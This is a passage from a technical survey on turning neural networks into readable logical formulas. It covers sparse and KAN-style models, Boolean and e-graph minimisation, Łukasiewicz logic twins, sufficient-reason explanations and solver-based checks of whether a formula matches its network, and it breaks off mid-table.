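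Logic Explained Networks, which Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues introduced in 2021, leave the weights fractional and limit how many inputs each rule can contain. The inputs are truth values for named concepts, such as "has a red beak", and the network produces a DNF formula for each class.

In a 2022 version by Barbiero and colleagues, the network gives each input a share of importance for each class, based on the size of the weights that leave the input. The shares for a class add up to 1, and inputs with small shares have only a weak effect on the rest of the network. Training adds a penalty proportional to the entropy of the shares, −Σ α·log α, where α is one input's share. The entropy is 2 bits for four equal shares, 1 bit for two equal shares, and 0 when one input has the whole share. The penalty therefore pushes each class towards relying on few inputs.

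After training, the method drops the inputs with small shares and builds the DNF from the training examples, with one term per distinct pattern, as NEUROLOGIC does. With k inputs left, the DNF has at most 2^k terms of k literals each, which is 24 literals for three inputs and 10,240 for ten. Most of the reduction in length therefore comes from the penalty.

The DNF isn't exact, because the network still receives weak signals from the dropped inputs and because some patterns never occur in the training data. A stronger penalty shortens the rules further, but it lowers accuracy whenever a class depends on many inputs. For example, no three-input rule is a good substitute for a vote among 21 inputs. For images, someone also has to supply the concepts, usually with another network that is itself opaque.

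### A curve on every connection

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, has an adjustable curve on every connection instead of a weight, and its neurons only add their inputs. The curves are usually splines, chains of short polynomial pieces. Exclusive-or needs three curves. Two are straight lines that carry x1 and x2 to a hidden neuron, which outputs their sum s, and the third applies 1 − |1 − s| to give the output. If we can recognise the function each curve represents, we can combine those functions to get the network's formula.

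The standard method for getting a short equation penalises the size of the curves during training, so that many become nearly flat. It then prunes neurons whose incoming or outgoing curves are all close to zero. Finally, it fits each remaining curve with functions from a library, such as sine, logarithm and square. Each candidate g is fitted in the form a·g(bx + c) + d, and the method picks the best match.

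Pruning shortens the formula considerably. A KAN with five inputs, five hidden neurons and one output has 30 curves. If all of them became named functions, the equation would have 319 nodes. If pruning leaves two inputs and one hidden neuron, the equation has 30 nodes.

Choosing the named functions is the unreliable step. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues point out in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) that several functions often fit the same curve about equally well. For example, 200·(1 − cos(x/10)) differs from x² by less than 0.001 between −1 and 1, but at x = 30 it equals about 398, while x² equals 900. Small changes to the random seed or the training settings can therefore change which function is chosen, and a wrong choice on one connection distorts the inputs to all the later ones.

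Sovrano and colleagues' remedy is to test each candidate function inside the network. Their method replaces the most important remaining curve with one named function at a time, briefly retrains the whole network after each, and keeps the function that gives the lowest overall error. This takes a lot of computation, with 45,000 training steps for 30 curves, 15 candidates and 100 steps per trial. A variant that needs less computation trains with the whole library on every connection and uses adjustable gates to narrow it down. In the best case, testing candidates in context cut the median test error by 99.8% compared with fitting each curve separately. These experiments switched off the usual preference for simple functions, so the gain is in stability and accuracy rather than length.

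Sometimes no named function fits a learned curve. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2025) trained a KAN on sin(x)/x. It predicted the values accurately, but its "symbolic fidelity", their term for the share of active curves that closely match a short expression, was 0%. This measure is different from agreement between a formula and a network.

Bagrow and Bongard's own version builds the named functions into the training. Each curve is a sum of named functions, other standard terms and a spline, each with a gate that training can close. The training objective penalises every open gate. With 1,000 training examples and the standard setting, an extra term is worthwhile only if it lowers the mean squared error by about 0.7%. This version reached 100% on sin(x)/x, and in their other tests it generally had higher symbolic fidelity, often with far smaller networks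 and competitive accuracy. The comparison may favour it somewhat, since the functions used for scoring overlap with those it trained on. Bagrow and Bongard also warn that the full equation can still be cumbersome even when every curve in the network has a name.

### Pruning a network of operators

SymbolNet (Tsoi, Loncar and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed set of mathematical operations, such as sines, exponentials and products, in place of ordinary neurons. The equation is easy to read off, but without pruning it would be enormous.

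Most pruning methods train the network, delete the small weights and then retrain to recover accuracy. SymbolNet trains and prunes in a single run. Each weight has its own adjustable threshold and counts as zero while its absolute value is below that threshold. Inputs and operations also have thresholds. A pruned sine passes its input through unchanged, and a pruned product becomes a sum. A penalty pushes all the thresholds up and fades as the network approaches the share of deletions the user asked for. A deleted weight can return if its absolute value exceeds its threshold again.

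Tsoi and colleagues tested SymbolNet on jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce at the Large Hadron Collider. The task is to identify which of five kinds of particle started a jet, using 16 measurements. One solution consists of five equations that average 16 nodes each, and the equation for the Z boson is just 0.43·exp(−6.9·c²), where c is one of the measurements. Together, the equations classify 71% of jets correctly, compared with 75% for a network with thousands of parameters.

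Classifying images takes longer equations. For handwritten digits, ten equations with an average of 90 nodes reached 80% accuracy, and it took about 300 nodes each to reach 90%, while ordinary networks easily exceed 98%. These node counts slightly understate the equations' length, because Tsoi and colleagues count a sum of any number of terms as one operation. The shortest equations are no easier to understand. The one for the digit 3 is a weighted sum of 18 pixels, and nobody could say why pixel 563 has a weight of 0.36.

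SymbolNet is designed mainly for speed. On a programmable chip, a set of its jet equations gave an answer in 10 nanoseconds, compared with 55 for a heavily compressed network, and used about a fortieth of the chip's lookup tables.

### Language models with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pruned language models during training in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

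The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of components with which the model still gives the right answer a probability of about 86% when all other components are frozen at their average values. The circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

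One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and amounts to a one-line program. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a bracket signal over the whole text and checks whether the average is high enough, rather than counting the open brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did, both in the complete model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error that nobody had been looking for is better evidence for the explanation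 than the circuit's small size is.

Each of the two circuits covers one narrow task. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit doesn't show what most of them do on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights across all kinds of text. For each weight, a language model wrote short Python functions to predict where removing the weight would matter, though not to explain what the weight does. They then removed the weight everywhere except where the best function applied, and checked on new text whether the model recovered. The functions passed this test reliably for 15% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparsity therefore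 helps a great deal, but even in Gao and colleagues' model the method found no reliable short description for about 85% of the non-zero weights.

The circuits may also be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same pruning method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit for a real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes. If pruning can assemble a circuit for something the model never learned, a small circuit is weak evidence about how the model works. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

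### What sparse training costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and to run as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a model of fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, lists the same limits on scale and computing.

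Limiting the number of active neurons may be more efficient than limiting the number of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer can be active at a time. It needed eight times as many neurons per layer as an ordinary model to predict the next word equally well. Descriptions of its neurons were 87% accurate at predicting when the neurons would fire, compared with 61% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. A median of 12 neurons, not counting the attention heads, was enough to reproduce the model's prediction for a single prompt, but each prompt needs its own circuit.

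Retraining may not be necessary for circuits of moderate size. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control how an ordinary language model matches verbs to their subjects.

### Should the model be a formula from the start?

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in a 2019 article that urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Rudin argued that an explanation can't agree completely with an opaque model, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation is right about 90% of cases, a judge or doctor doesn't know whether the case at hand is among the other 10%. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it doesn't need a separate explanation.

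Rudin thinks people exaggerate how much accuracy simple models lose. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, very different methods often perform about equally well, and if many models fit equally well, there is a good chance that a simple one is among them. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS does.

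Critics reply that interpretable models can't do the tasks people use opaque ones for. Nobody has a rule list that writes software or translates a contract, and the results for digits and sparse transformers show how quickly interpretability gets harder to achieve once the inputs are pixels or words. Rudin's answer for some image tasks is to use networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with typical examples, but this approach doesn't extend to a general-purpose language model.

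The two sides are mostly discussing different tasks. Rudin's argument is strong for a table of 22 medical measurements, where it is reasonable to require evidence that an opaque model is more accurate before using it. Leandro's averages are a useful warning even there, since a formula can be easy to read and still do no better than guessing. For language models, the reply seems right for now.

Gao and colleagues have tried a compromise that keeps the ordinary, opaque model. They train a sparse model next to it, along with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit,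 meant to make the ordinary model treat "return True" like "while True", had a weaker effect.

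## Shortening a formula that is too long

Someone who can't retrain a network, or who already has a long formula for it, can still try three things. The first is to rewrite the formula as a shorter one that computes the same function. If the result is still too long, they can name each repeated part and write it out only once. The last resort is to explain individual decisions instead of the whole network.

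### Merging terms

Boolean minimisation shortens a DNF in two steps. Take "at least 2 of a, b, c", written directly from its truth table with 12 literals:

```
(a and b and c) or (a and b and not c) or (a and not b and c) or (not a and b and c)
```

The first step merges terms that differ in a single literal. The first two terms become "a and b", because the answer is yes whether c is on or off. The first term also merges with each of the other two, which gives "a and c" and "b and c". The second step chooses the fewest merged terms that still cover every yes-input. Here the formula needs all three, so it has six literals. If we allow nesting, we can rewrite it as (a and (b or c)) or (b and c), which has five.

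A minimiser can shorten a formula further if it is given the inputs that never occur, because the formula may output either value on them. For the vote among five sensors that always agree, this can cut the DNF from 30 literals to one.

Both steps can take too long on a large formula. The number of merged terms can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and choosing the smallest selection is also a hard problem.

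### How hard it is to find the shortest formula

*Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions* (Jaakkola, 2026) studies the general problem, in which formulas can nest freely. The problem is to decide, given a formula and a number k, whether there is an equivalent formula with at most k occurrences of variables. Jaakkola treats this as the problem of explaining a classifier completely and faithfully, since such an explanation must compute the same function as the classifier and can only be improved by making it shorter.

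Showing that a formula can be shortened requires a shorter candidate and a check that it agrees with the original on every input. This check is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems with this structure, in which something must exist that meets a condition for every input. Jaakkola proves that minimisation is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, meaning that a fast program can translate any problem in the class into a minimisation problem. An algorithm that minimised every formula in polynomial time would therefore mean that P equals NP, which most researchers doubt.

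The question had been open since at least 1979. Umans proved the same result for DNFs, and Buchfuhrer and Umans proved a weaker version for general formulas in 2008. Their translation needed the minimum length of an auxiliary formula. They couldn't calculate that length, so the translation required solving other minimisation problems. Jaakkola's version gives the required length explicitly. The AI model GPT-Sol-6.1 found the proof.

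The proof encodes a covering problem in a formula. Suppose we have n conditions, at least one of which holds on any input, and want to know whether some k of them are enough to cover every input. Jaakkola builds a formula that lists n variables, one for each condition. A shorter equivalent formula can omit variables from this list only if the conditions for the remaining ones still cover every input, so finding the shortest formula also finds the smallest cover.

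This result concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how long minimisation takes on a typical formula. Minimisation can also be easier for restricted kinds of formula. *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* (2011) reports that for Horn formulas, which consist of rules such as "if a and b, then c" with no negated conditions, the problem is only NP-complete. For formulas that join two-literal clauses with "and", it takes polynomial time. The difficulty also depends on which operators are allowed. For any set of operators, minimisation either takes polynomial time or is at least as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. *Modal Fragments* (2026) adds that the dividing line is the same whether we count every copy of a repeated part or count it once.

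### Storing many equations at once

Programs usually simplify equations by applying algebraic rules such as x + x = 2·x. The order of the rules can affect the result. Suppose a program is simplifying (2·x)/2 and first rewrites 2·x as x + x. If it discards the old form, the rule that cancels the two 2s no longer applies, and the program is left with (x + x)/2.

Equality saturation avoids this by keeping every form. It stores them in an equality graph, or e-graph, which groups equivalent expressions into classes. An operator in the graph takes classes as its inputs instead of particular expressions. The procedure has four steps:

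1. Find every place where a rule applies.
2. Add the new forms without deleting the old ones.
3. Merge classes that have turned out to be equal.
4. Repeat until nothing changes or time runs out.

*Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (de Franca and Kronberger, 2025) illustrates the e-graph with the expression 2x·(x + x). As a tree, this expression has seven nodes. If all three x's share one node, it has five. In the e-graph, 2x and x + x belong to the same class, so the whole expression is that class multiplied by itself, and the rule y·y = y² applies even though the two factors are written differently. The result, (2x)², has four nodes. To find such a result, the program records the smallest expression in each class and builds the final equation from those.

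Keeping every version of an equation is practical because the versions share parts. If an equation has ten parts and each can be written in two ways, there are 1,024 versions, but the e-graph needs to store only the 20 versions of the parts. *BoolE* (2025) uses the same technique for Boolean logic in hardware design, and notes that an e-graph can hold exponentially many expressions in linear space.

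However, the graph can grow without limit. The rule x = (x + 1) − 1, for example, applies again to the x + 1 it has created. *rEGGression* (2025) warns that the procedure often can't reach the point where the rules no longer change the graph. In practice, the program stops at a time limit and returns the shortest form it has found, which may not be the shortest possible.

An earlier study found that up to 60% of the expressions a symbolic regression search visits are equivalent to ones it has already visited. De Franca and Kronberger use e-graphs during the search. Their program also removes unnecessary constants. If θ1 and θ2 are both adjustable, θ1·x/θ2 can express only what θ1·x can, so the program drops θ2. Removing such constants shortens the equation and makes the remaining ones easier to fit.

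No exact rewriting can remove a term that affects the output. When PySR added a fraction containing a sine to its formula for multiplication, the longer formula computed something different from x0·x1, so exact rewriting could not reduce it to x0·x1. Rewriting also can't make a formula shorter than the lower bound for the function it computes. For example, any formula for the parity of 16 inputs that uses only "and", "or" and "not" needs at least 256 literals.

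### What the axioms can reach

A minimiser for Łukasiewicz formulas needs rules that hold for every truth value from 0 to 1. By Chang's completeness theorem, a short list of axioms is enough. Most of them are familiar from Boolean logic, such as x ⊙ ¬x = 0 and x ⊕ 0 = x. In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei use them to remove a useless branch from a network:

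```
  (x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y))
= (x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y))     reorder
= (x ⊙ y) ⊕ (0 ⊙ 0)                   x ⊙ ¬x = 0
= (x ⊙ y) ⊕ 0                         x ⊙ 0 = 0
= x ⊙ y                               x ⊕ 0 = x
```

The formula shrinks from six literals to two, and the network shrinks to a single neuron.

The least obvious axiom is (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x. Both sides equal the larger of x and y. Applying the axiom rearranges a network across at least three layers, which no series of changes within single layers can do, though it doesn't shorten the formula by itself. Networks that use the smooth tanh function instead of ReLU have no such rearrangements.

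Zhang and Bölcskei prove that two ReLU networks with whole-number weights compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms can turn one network's formula into the other's in a finite number of steps. The result applies to networks that output values between 0 and 1 and have no neuron that is always on, always off, a duplicate of another in its layer, or connected to nothing in the next layer. Fractional weights require extra axioms for division, and real weights require axioms for multiplication by fixed numbers.

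The theorem doesn't limit the number of steps, though, and the formula may have to get longer before it gets shorter. In Boolean logic, the standard way to turn a formula into any equivalent one is to expand it into its truth-table DNF first. This doesn't work with infinitely many truth values, because there is no finite truth table.

Łukasiewicz logic also lacks the most useful Boolean shortcut, x ⊕ x = x, because at x = ½ the left side is 1. If we care only about inputs of 0 and 1, we can add this rule, which shortens some formulas. The formula for one tooth of the sawtooth, (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), becomes x ⊙ ¬x, which is always 0. This is correct for binary inputs because the tooth is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and rises only in between.

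### Naming the shared parts

Naming repeated parts can shorten a formula that rewriting cannot shorten further. For the parity of 16 inputs, a chain of named exclusive-ors takes 15 definitions of four literals each, or 60 literals, compared with 98,302 when each definition is substituted into the next. The order in which the formula combines the inputs no longer affects its length, because each part is written out only once.

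Names also shorten the formula for "at least 11 of 21". We can add up the inputs in binary and compare the total with 11. This takes 53 definitions and 209 literals, while the DNF takes nearly four million literals. But a reader would have to work through all 53 definitions to discover that they count votes.

### A twin about the size of its network

In their method, PolyTwin, Preto and Finger use names to build logical twins, which match a network exactly. They compare PolyTwin with two earlier constructions that can grow exponentially.

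The first, Regional-Lattice, lists the network's linear pieces with the region of inputs where each applies, then joins the pieces with minimum and maximum operations. A network with five hidden layers of seven neurons has 3 × 2³⁵, or about 103 billion, on-off patterns to consider. Most of them correspond to no input, and one such network had 638 regions. But the method must solve an optimisation problem for every pair of regions. It also relies on a property that the regions don't always have. The regions lacked it in three of 700 random networks, so the formulas for those three may have been wrong.

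The second construction, Compositional, adapts Zhang and Bölcskei's algorithm, which splits each ReLU neuron into slices. Preto and Finger give every neuron a name, so they don't have to paste one neuron's formula into another's, but the number of slices per neuron still multiplies from layer to layer. If each layer has five neurons and all weights are 1, a neuron in the first layer needs about five slices, one in the second about 25, and one in the third about 125.

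PolyTwin rescales the neurons instead of slicing them. If a neuron's output can't exceed M, the method divides the output by M and multiplies the next layer's weights by M to compensate. The number of neurons stays the same. In the exclusive-or network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) can reach 2, so PolyTwin replaces it with t1 = ½·x1 + ½·x2. The second hidden neuron, t2 = σ(x1 + x2 − 1), needs no scaling. The output h1 − 2·h2 becomes 2·t1 − 2·t2.

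The weight ½ is a problem, because plain Łukasiewicz logic has no formula for half of x. The twin gets around this by adding side conditions that must be completely true. The connective ↔ is completely true only when its two sides are equal, and → only when the left side is no larger than the right. So the condition h ↔ ¬h forces h to be ½. Here is a twin of the exclusive-or network built on these principles and simplified by hand:

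```
h ↔ ¬h                       h is ½
y1 ⊕ y1 ↔ x1,   y1 → h       y1 is half of x1
y2 ⊕ y2 ↔ x2,   y2 → h       y2 is half of x2
t1 ↔ y1 ⊕ y2                 first hidden neuron, halved
t2 ↔ x1 ⊙ x2                 second hidden neuron
d ↔ t1 ⊙ ¬t2                 t1 − t2, or 0 if that is negative
out ↔ d ⊕ d                  the network's output
```

The condition y1 → h is necessary because, when x1 is 1, any y1 of at least ½ satisfies y1 ⊕ y1 ↔ x1.

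The names t1 and t2 are linking variables. The output's formula refers to a hidden neuron by its variable, and a separate condition sets the variable equal to the neuron's value. The neuron's formula therefore appears only once, however many neurons in the next layer use its value. Linking variables also keep the formula short when weights are large. To multiply a value by 1,000, the twin doubles it nine times, names each result, and adds the results that total 1,000 times the value, instead of adding 1,000 copies.

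Variables occur 24 times in this twin, compared with four times in the ordinary formula for exclusive-or. The method is worthwhile only for larger networks, where substitution would make far more copies. Preto and Finger prove that, for any network, the twin's size and the time to build it grow only polynomially with the length of the network's description.

On random networks with five hidden layers and up to seven neurons per layer, Compositional was much faster than Regional-Lattice but produced larger twins. PolyTwin was faster than Compositional and produced smaller twins, and its advantage became clear in tests with up to 20 neurons per layer. On networks with ten hidden layers and 500 neurons, PolyTwin took no more than five seconds on average. The program rounds weights to fractions of limited size, so in practice the twin can exactly match only a slightly rounded version of the network.

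The experiments measured the time needed to build a twin, but not the time a solver needs to prove anything about it. Satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic is NP-complete, so a compact twin can still be hard to check. The reduction in size is still progress for verification, because a solver cannot check a formula that is too large to write down.

The twin is much less useful to a human reader. Each neuron's formula must include every input that has a non-zero weight, so the twin of a network with 30,100 weights has at least about that many variable occurrences. This is far fewer than the 100 million literals that substitution would produce, but the twin is still about as large as the network, and most of its names only label the output of a neuron. Preto and Finger acknowledge that large formulas may not be readable. They suggest that the regional form, although harder to compute and not necessarily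 compact, may support other kinds of interpretation because it doesn't copy the network's layout.

### Explaining one decision

If no formula for the whole network is short enough, we can look for a sufficient reason (also called an abductive explanation) for a single decision. This is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. The guarantee is proven, whereas SLIME's local equations only approximate the network near an input.

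A simple deletion algorithm finds one:

1. Start with every input fixed at its actual value.
2. Free one input and ask a verifier whether the decision can now change.
3. If it can, fix the input again. If not, leave it free.
4. Go on to the next input until each has had its turn.

Suppose a network computes "at least 11 of 21", and the first 15 inputs are on. The algorithm can free x1 to x4, because the other 11 active inputs still guarantee a yes. It can't free x5 as well, because only ten inputs would then be certain to be on. It therefore keeps x5 to x15 and frees the six inputs that are off, which leaves a reason with 11 literals. A reason for a no also has 11 literals, because 11 inputs must be off to rule out a majority.

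The result is minimal: every value in it is necessary. An input the algorithm keeps stays necessary, because freeing other inputs later can only make the decision easier to change. But a minimal reason isn't always the shortest. For the formula "a or (b and c)" with all three inputs on, testing a first gives the reason "b and c are on", while testing b first gives "a is on".

Some decisions have no short reason. For parity, as for exclusive-or, the reason must list every input.

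### Sufficient reasons for images

Verifying a network over all possible images is usually too slow, so recent methods let the free pixels change only slightly. The resulting guarantee is much weaker than the one for Shi and colleagues' three pixels, because it doesn't cover images that are completely different outside the fixed pixels.

VeriX and its successor VeriX+ use the deletion idea. VeriX+ saves time by testing pixels in batches. The results of both programs depend on the order in which they test the pixels. The best order starts with the least important pixels, but the purpose of the explanation is to find out which pixels matter.

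*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once without choosing an order. It adds up the most that each pixel could reduce the correct class's lead, and frees a set of pixels only if the total is less than the lead. If the lead is 1.0 and three pixels could reduce it by at most 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, FAME can free the first two, for a total of 0.7, but not all three. Testing pixels separately and freeing all that pass would be unsafe, because if the decision is "a or b" and both are on, either can be freed alone, but not both together.

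These worst-case effects are calculated from linear bounds on the network, which are quick to compute but usually overestimate the effects. FAME tightens the bounds by recalculating them as it frees pixels and by limiting how many of the other pixels may change at once. It tests the remaining pixels one by one. The full procedure then uses deliberate attacks to find pixels that must stay fixed, and finally runs VeriX+ to make the reason minimal.

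Boumazouza and colleagues compared this procedure with VeriX+ alone on handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Free pixels could change by 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the signs. The table shows the average number of fixed inputs and the time per explanation:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 inputs, 13.9 s | 224 inputs, 13.7 s |
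| MNIST, convolutional | 160 inputs, 56.7 s | 114 inputs, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 inputs, 56.2 s | 333 inputs, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 inputs, 185.0 s | 322 inputs, 138.1 s |

FAME's explanations are larger on one of the four networks, although Boumazouza and colleagues state that they are consistently smaller. The speedup ranges from almost nothing to a factor of six. Without the final VeriX+ step, FAME needed only 7.4 seconds for the last network, and its explanations averaged 322 inputs, the same as with that step. FAME also produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network for which exact methods are too slow.

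Even the best of these averages is 114 pixels. People can view that many pixels as a highlighted region of the image, but a logical term with 114 literals would be hard to interpret.

### Conditions that relate inputs to each other

A sufficient reason fixes each input separately, so it can't express a condition such as "x1 is larger than x2". *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) allows an explanation to be any logical formula over the inputs that guarantees the decision.

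The solver obtains the formula by Craig interpolation. Let A be the statement that the input has its actual values, and let B be the statement that the network chooses a different class. A and B contradict each other. The solver uses a proof of this contradiction to derive the formula, which follows from A, contradicts B, and contains only the input variables. Any input that satisfies the formula must get the same class as the original input.

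One of their examples is a small network with three inputs between 0 and 4. Its weights imply that it assigns an input to the first class exactly when 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 4·x2. For the input (1, 1, 3), a minimal sufficient reason is "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1", which leaves only x3 free. The inequality is almost as short and covers every input in the class.

Real networks rarely have such a simple condition. Earlier interpolation methods timed out on networks with at most four layers, because each ReLU neuron adds a choice between on and off. Kolárik and colleagues reduce these choices by fixing neurons in the state they have for the given input. To keep the explanation correct, they add a condition that those neurons stay in that state. They can also leave free any neuron that changes state on the way to a nearby input of another class, or suggest which state the solver should try first instead of fixing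 a neuron's state.

These methods handled networks with up to 14 hidden layers, although some settings still timed out on the deepest ones. On images they were much faster than VeriX. VeriX+ didn't run successfully on most of these networks. The new methods' explanations also covered more inputs. In two-dimensional plots of a heart-attack dataset, VeriX's explanations were small rectangles, while the new ones followed the boundary between high and low risk. Surprisingly, fixing all the neurons usually gave the most general explanations, perhaps because the simpler problem is easier to generalise from.

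The drawback of these explanations is their length. A VeriX explanation takes up a few kilobytes, while one of these can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes. At 3,000 characters a page, 100 megabytes is about 33,000 pages for one decision. Judging by the reported dimensions, the largest networks in the experiments have only about 1.1 million weights, which take up less than five megabytes at 32 bits each, so the explanation of a single decision can be many times larger than the network.

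This is probably partly because a condition on a deep neuron can involve every pixel when written in terms of the inputs. In a network with 700 hidden neurons and 3,072 inputs, fixing all the neurons can produce over two million coefficients. One version of the interpolation method gives much smaller formulas, but most of them apply only to the original input.

Kolárik and colleagues argue that a formula's size doesn't prevent interpretation, because other programs can extract useful pictures from it within seconds. One picture shows how far a digit's pixels can darken without changing the answer. Such a picture is useful, but it shows one consequence of the formula rather than the formula itself.

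### What one decision cannot tell us

A local explanation covers only some inputs, so we can't use it to show that a network never approves a certain kind of loan, to predict the network's answers on new data in general, or to replace the network with something easier to edit.

A single minimal reason can also hide the rule behind the decision. When 15 of the 21 inputs are on, the rule "at least 11 of 21" has 1,365 different minimal reasons, one for each choice of 11 active inputs. The algorithm returns only one of them, such as "x5 to x15 are on". It would return the same reason for a network that checked only those 11 inputs, so the reader couldn't tell that the real network counts how many inputs are on.

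Collecting more reasons would eventually cover every yes-decision, but each reason is one term of the network's DNF. Full coverage requires all 352,716 reasons, which together form the same formula of nearly four million literals.

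## Testing whether a formula is faithful and usable

Most extracted formulas are approximate, and even an exact method can give a wrong formula if its program has a bug or rounds the weights. The simplest check is to run the formula and the network on the same inputs and count how often they disagree.

### Testing on a random sample

Suppose we draw 3,000 inputs at random and the formula agrees with the network on all of them. If the two differed on 0.1% of inputs, the chance of missing every difference would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. For n inputs without a disagreement, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million inputs. If we instead find five disagreements in 3,000 inputs, the observed rate is 0.17%, but the 95% upper limit rises to about 0.35%.

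This calculation assumes that we chose the formula before drawing the sample. Symbolic regression tries many candidates, and a wrong one can pass by luck. If we test 1,000 candidates on the same 3,000 inputs and keep one that never disagrees with the network, the limit rises to 0.33%. If the chosen formula also never disagrees with the network on 3,000 fresh inputs, the limit returns to 0.1%.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way. On inputs between 0 and 1, the exclusive-or network outputs 1 − |1 − x1 − x2|. Two simple polynomials match it on all four binary inputs but not in between:

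| | Network | x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 | (x1 − x2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Output at (½, ½) | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Average distance from the network on the unit square | – | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Share of the unit square where the yes-or-no answer differs | – | 25% | 66% |

The last row counts any output above ½ as a yes. No sample of binary inputs, however large, can distinguish the polynomials from the network. Eleven random points from the unit square would distinguish either polynomial from the network with over 95% probability, even if we compared only yes-or-no answers.

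### Searching for a disagreement

A solver can sometimes rule out every disagreement between a formula and the network, which testing on a sample of inputs can't do. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that verification programs prove a claim by searching for a counterexample and showing that there is none. To test a formula, we have the solver search a stated domain for an input on which the formula and the network differ by more than some tolerance.

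For the exclusive-or network and the equation 1 − |1 − x1 − x2|, the search has to compare the two in each of the network's three linear cases:

| Case | Network | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 < 0 | 0 | x1 + x2 |
| 0 ≤ x1 + x2 < 1 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 2 − x1 − x2 | 2 − x1 − x2 |

If the domain includes negative numbers, the solver finds a counterexample such as (−1, 0). If both inputs must lie between 0 and 1, the top row can't occur, so the solver proves that the two are equal.

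A network with 100 ReLU neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by calculating rough limits on the output for a whole region at once, and they split the region only when the limits are too loose to settle the question. This strategy, called branch and bound, can still take far too long. One benchmark converts satisfiability problems, a kind of logic puzzle, with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every satisfiability problem. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) studies how hard it is to check rules of the form "if the input meets this condition, then the output meets that one". It also examines whether the rules in a set contradict each other and whether they leave some inputs without an answer.

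### How large a network a solver can check

The test problems made from logic puzzles come from an annual competition for verifiers, whose latest results appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. These are its results on four groups of problems:

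| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of simulated control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6, over the whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5, over wide ranges | 186 of 186 |
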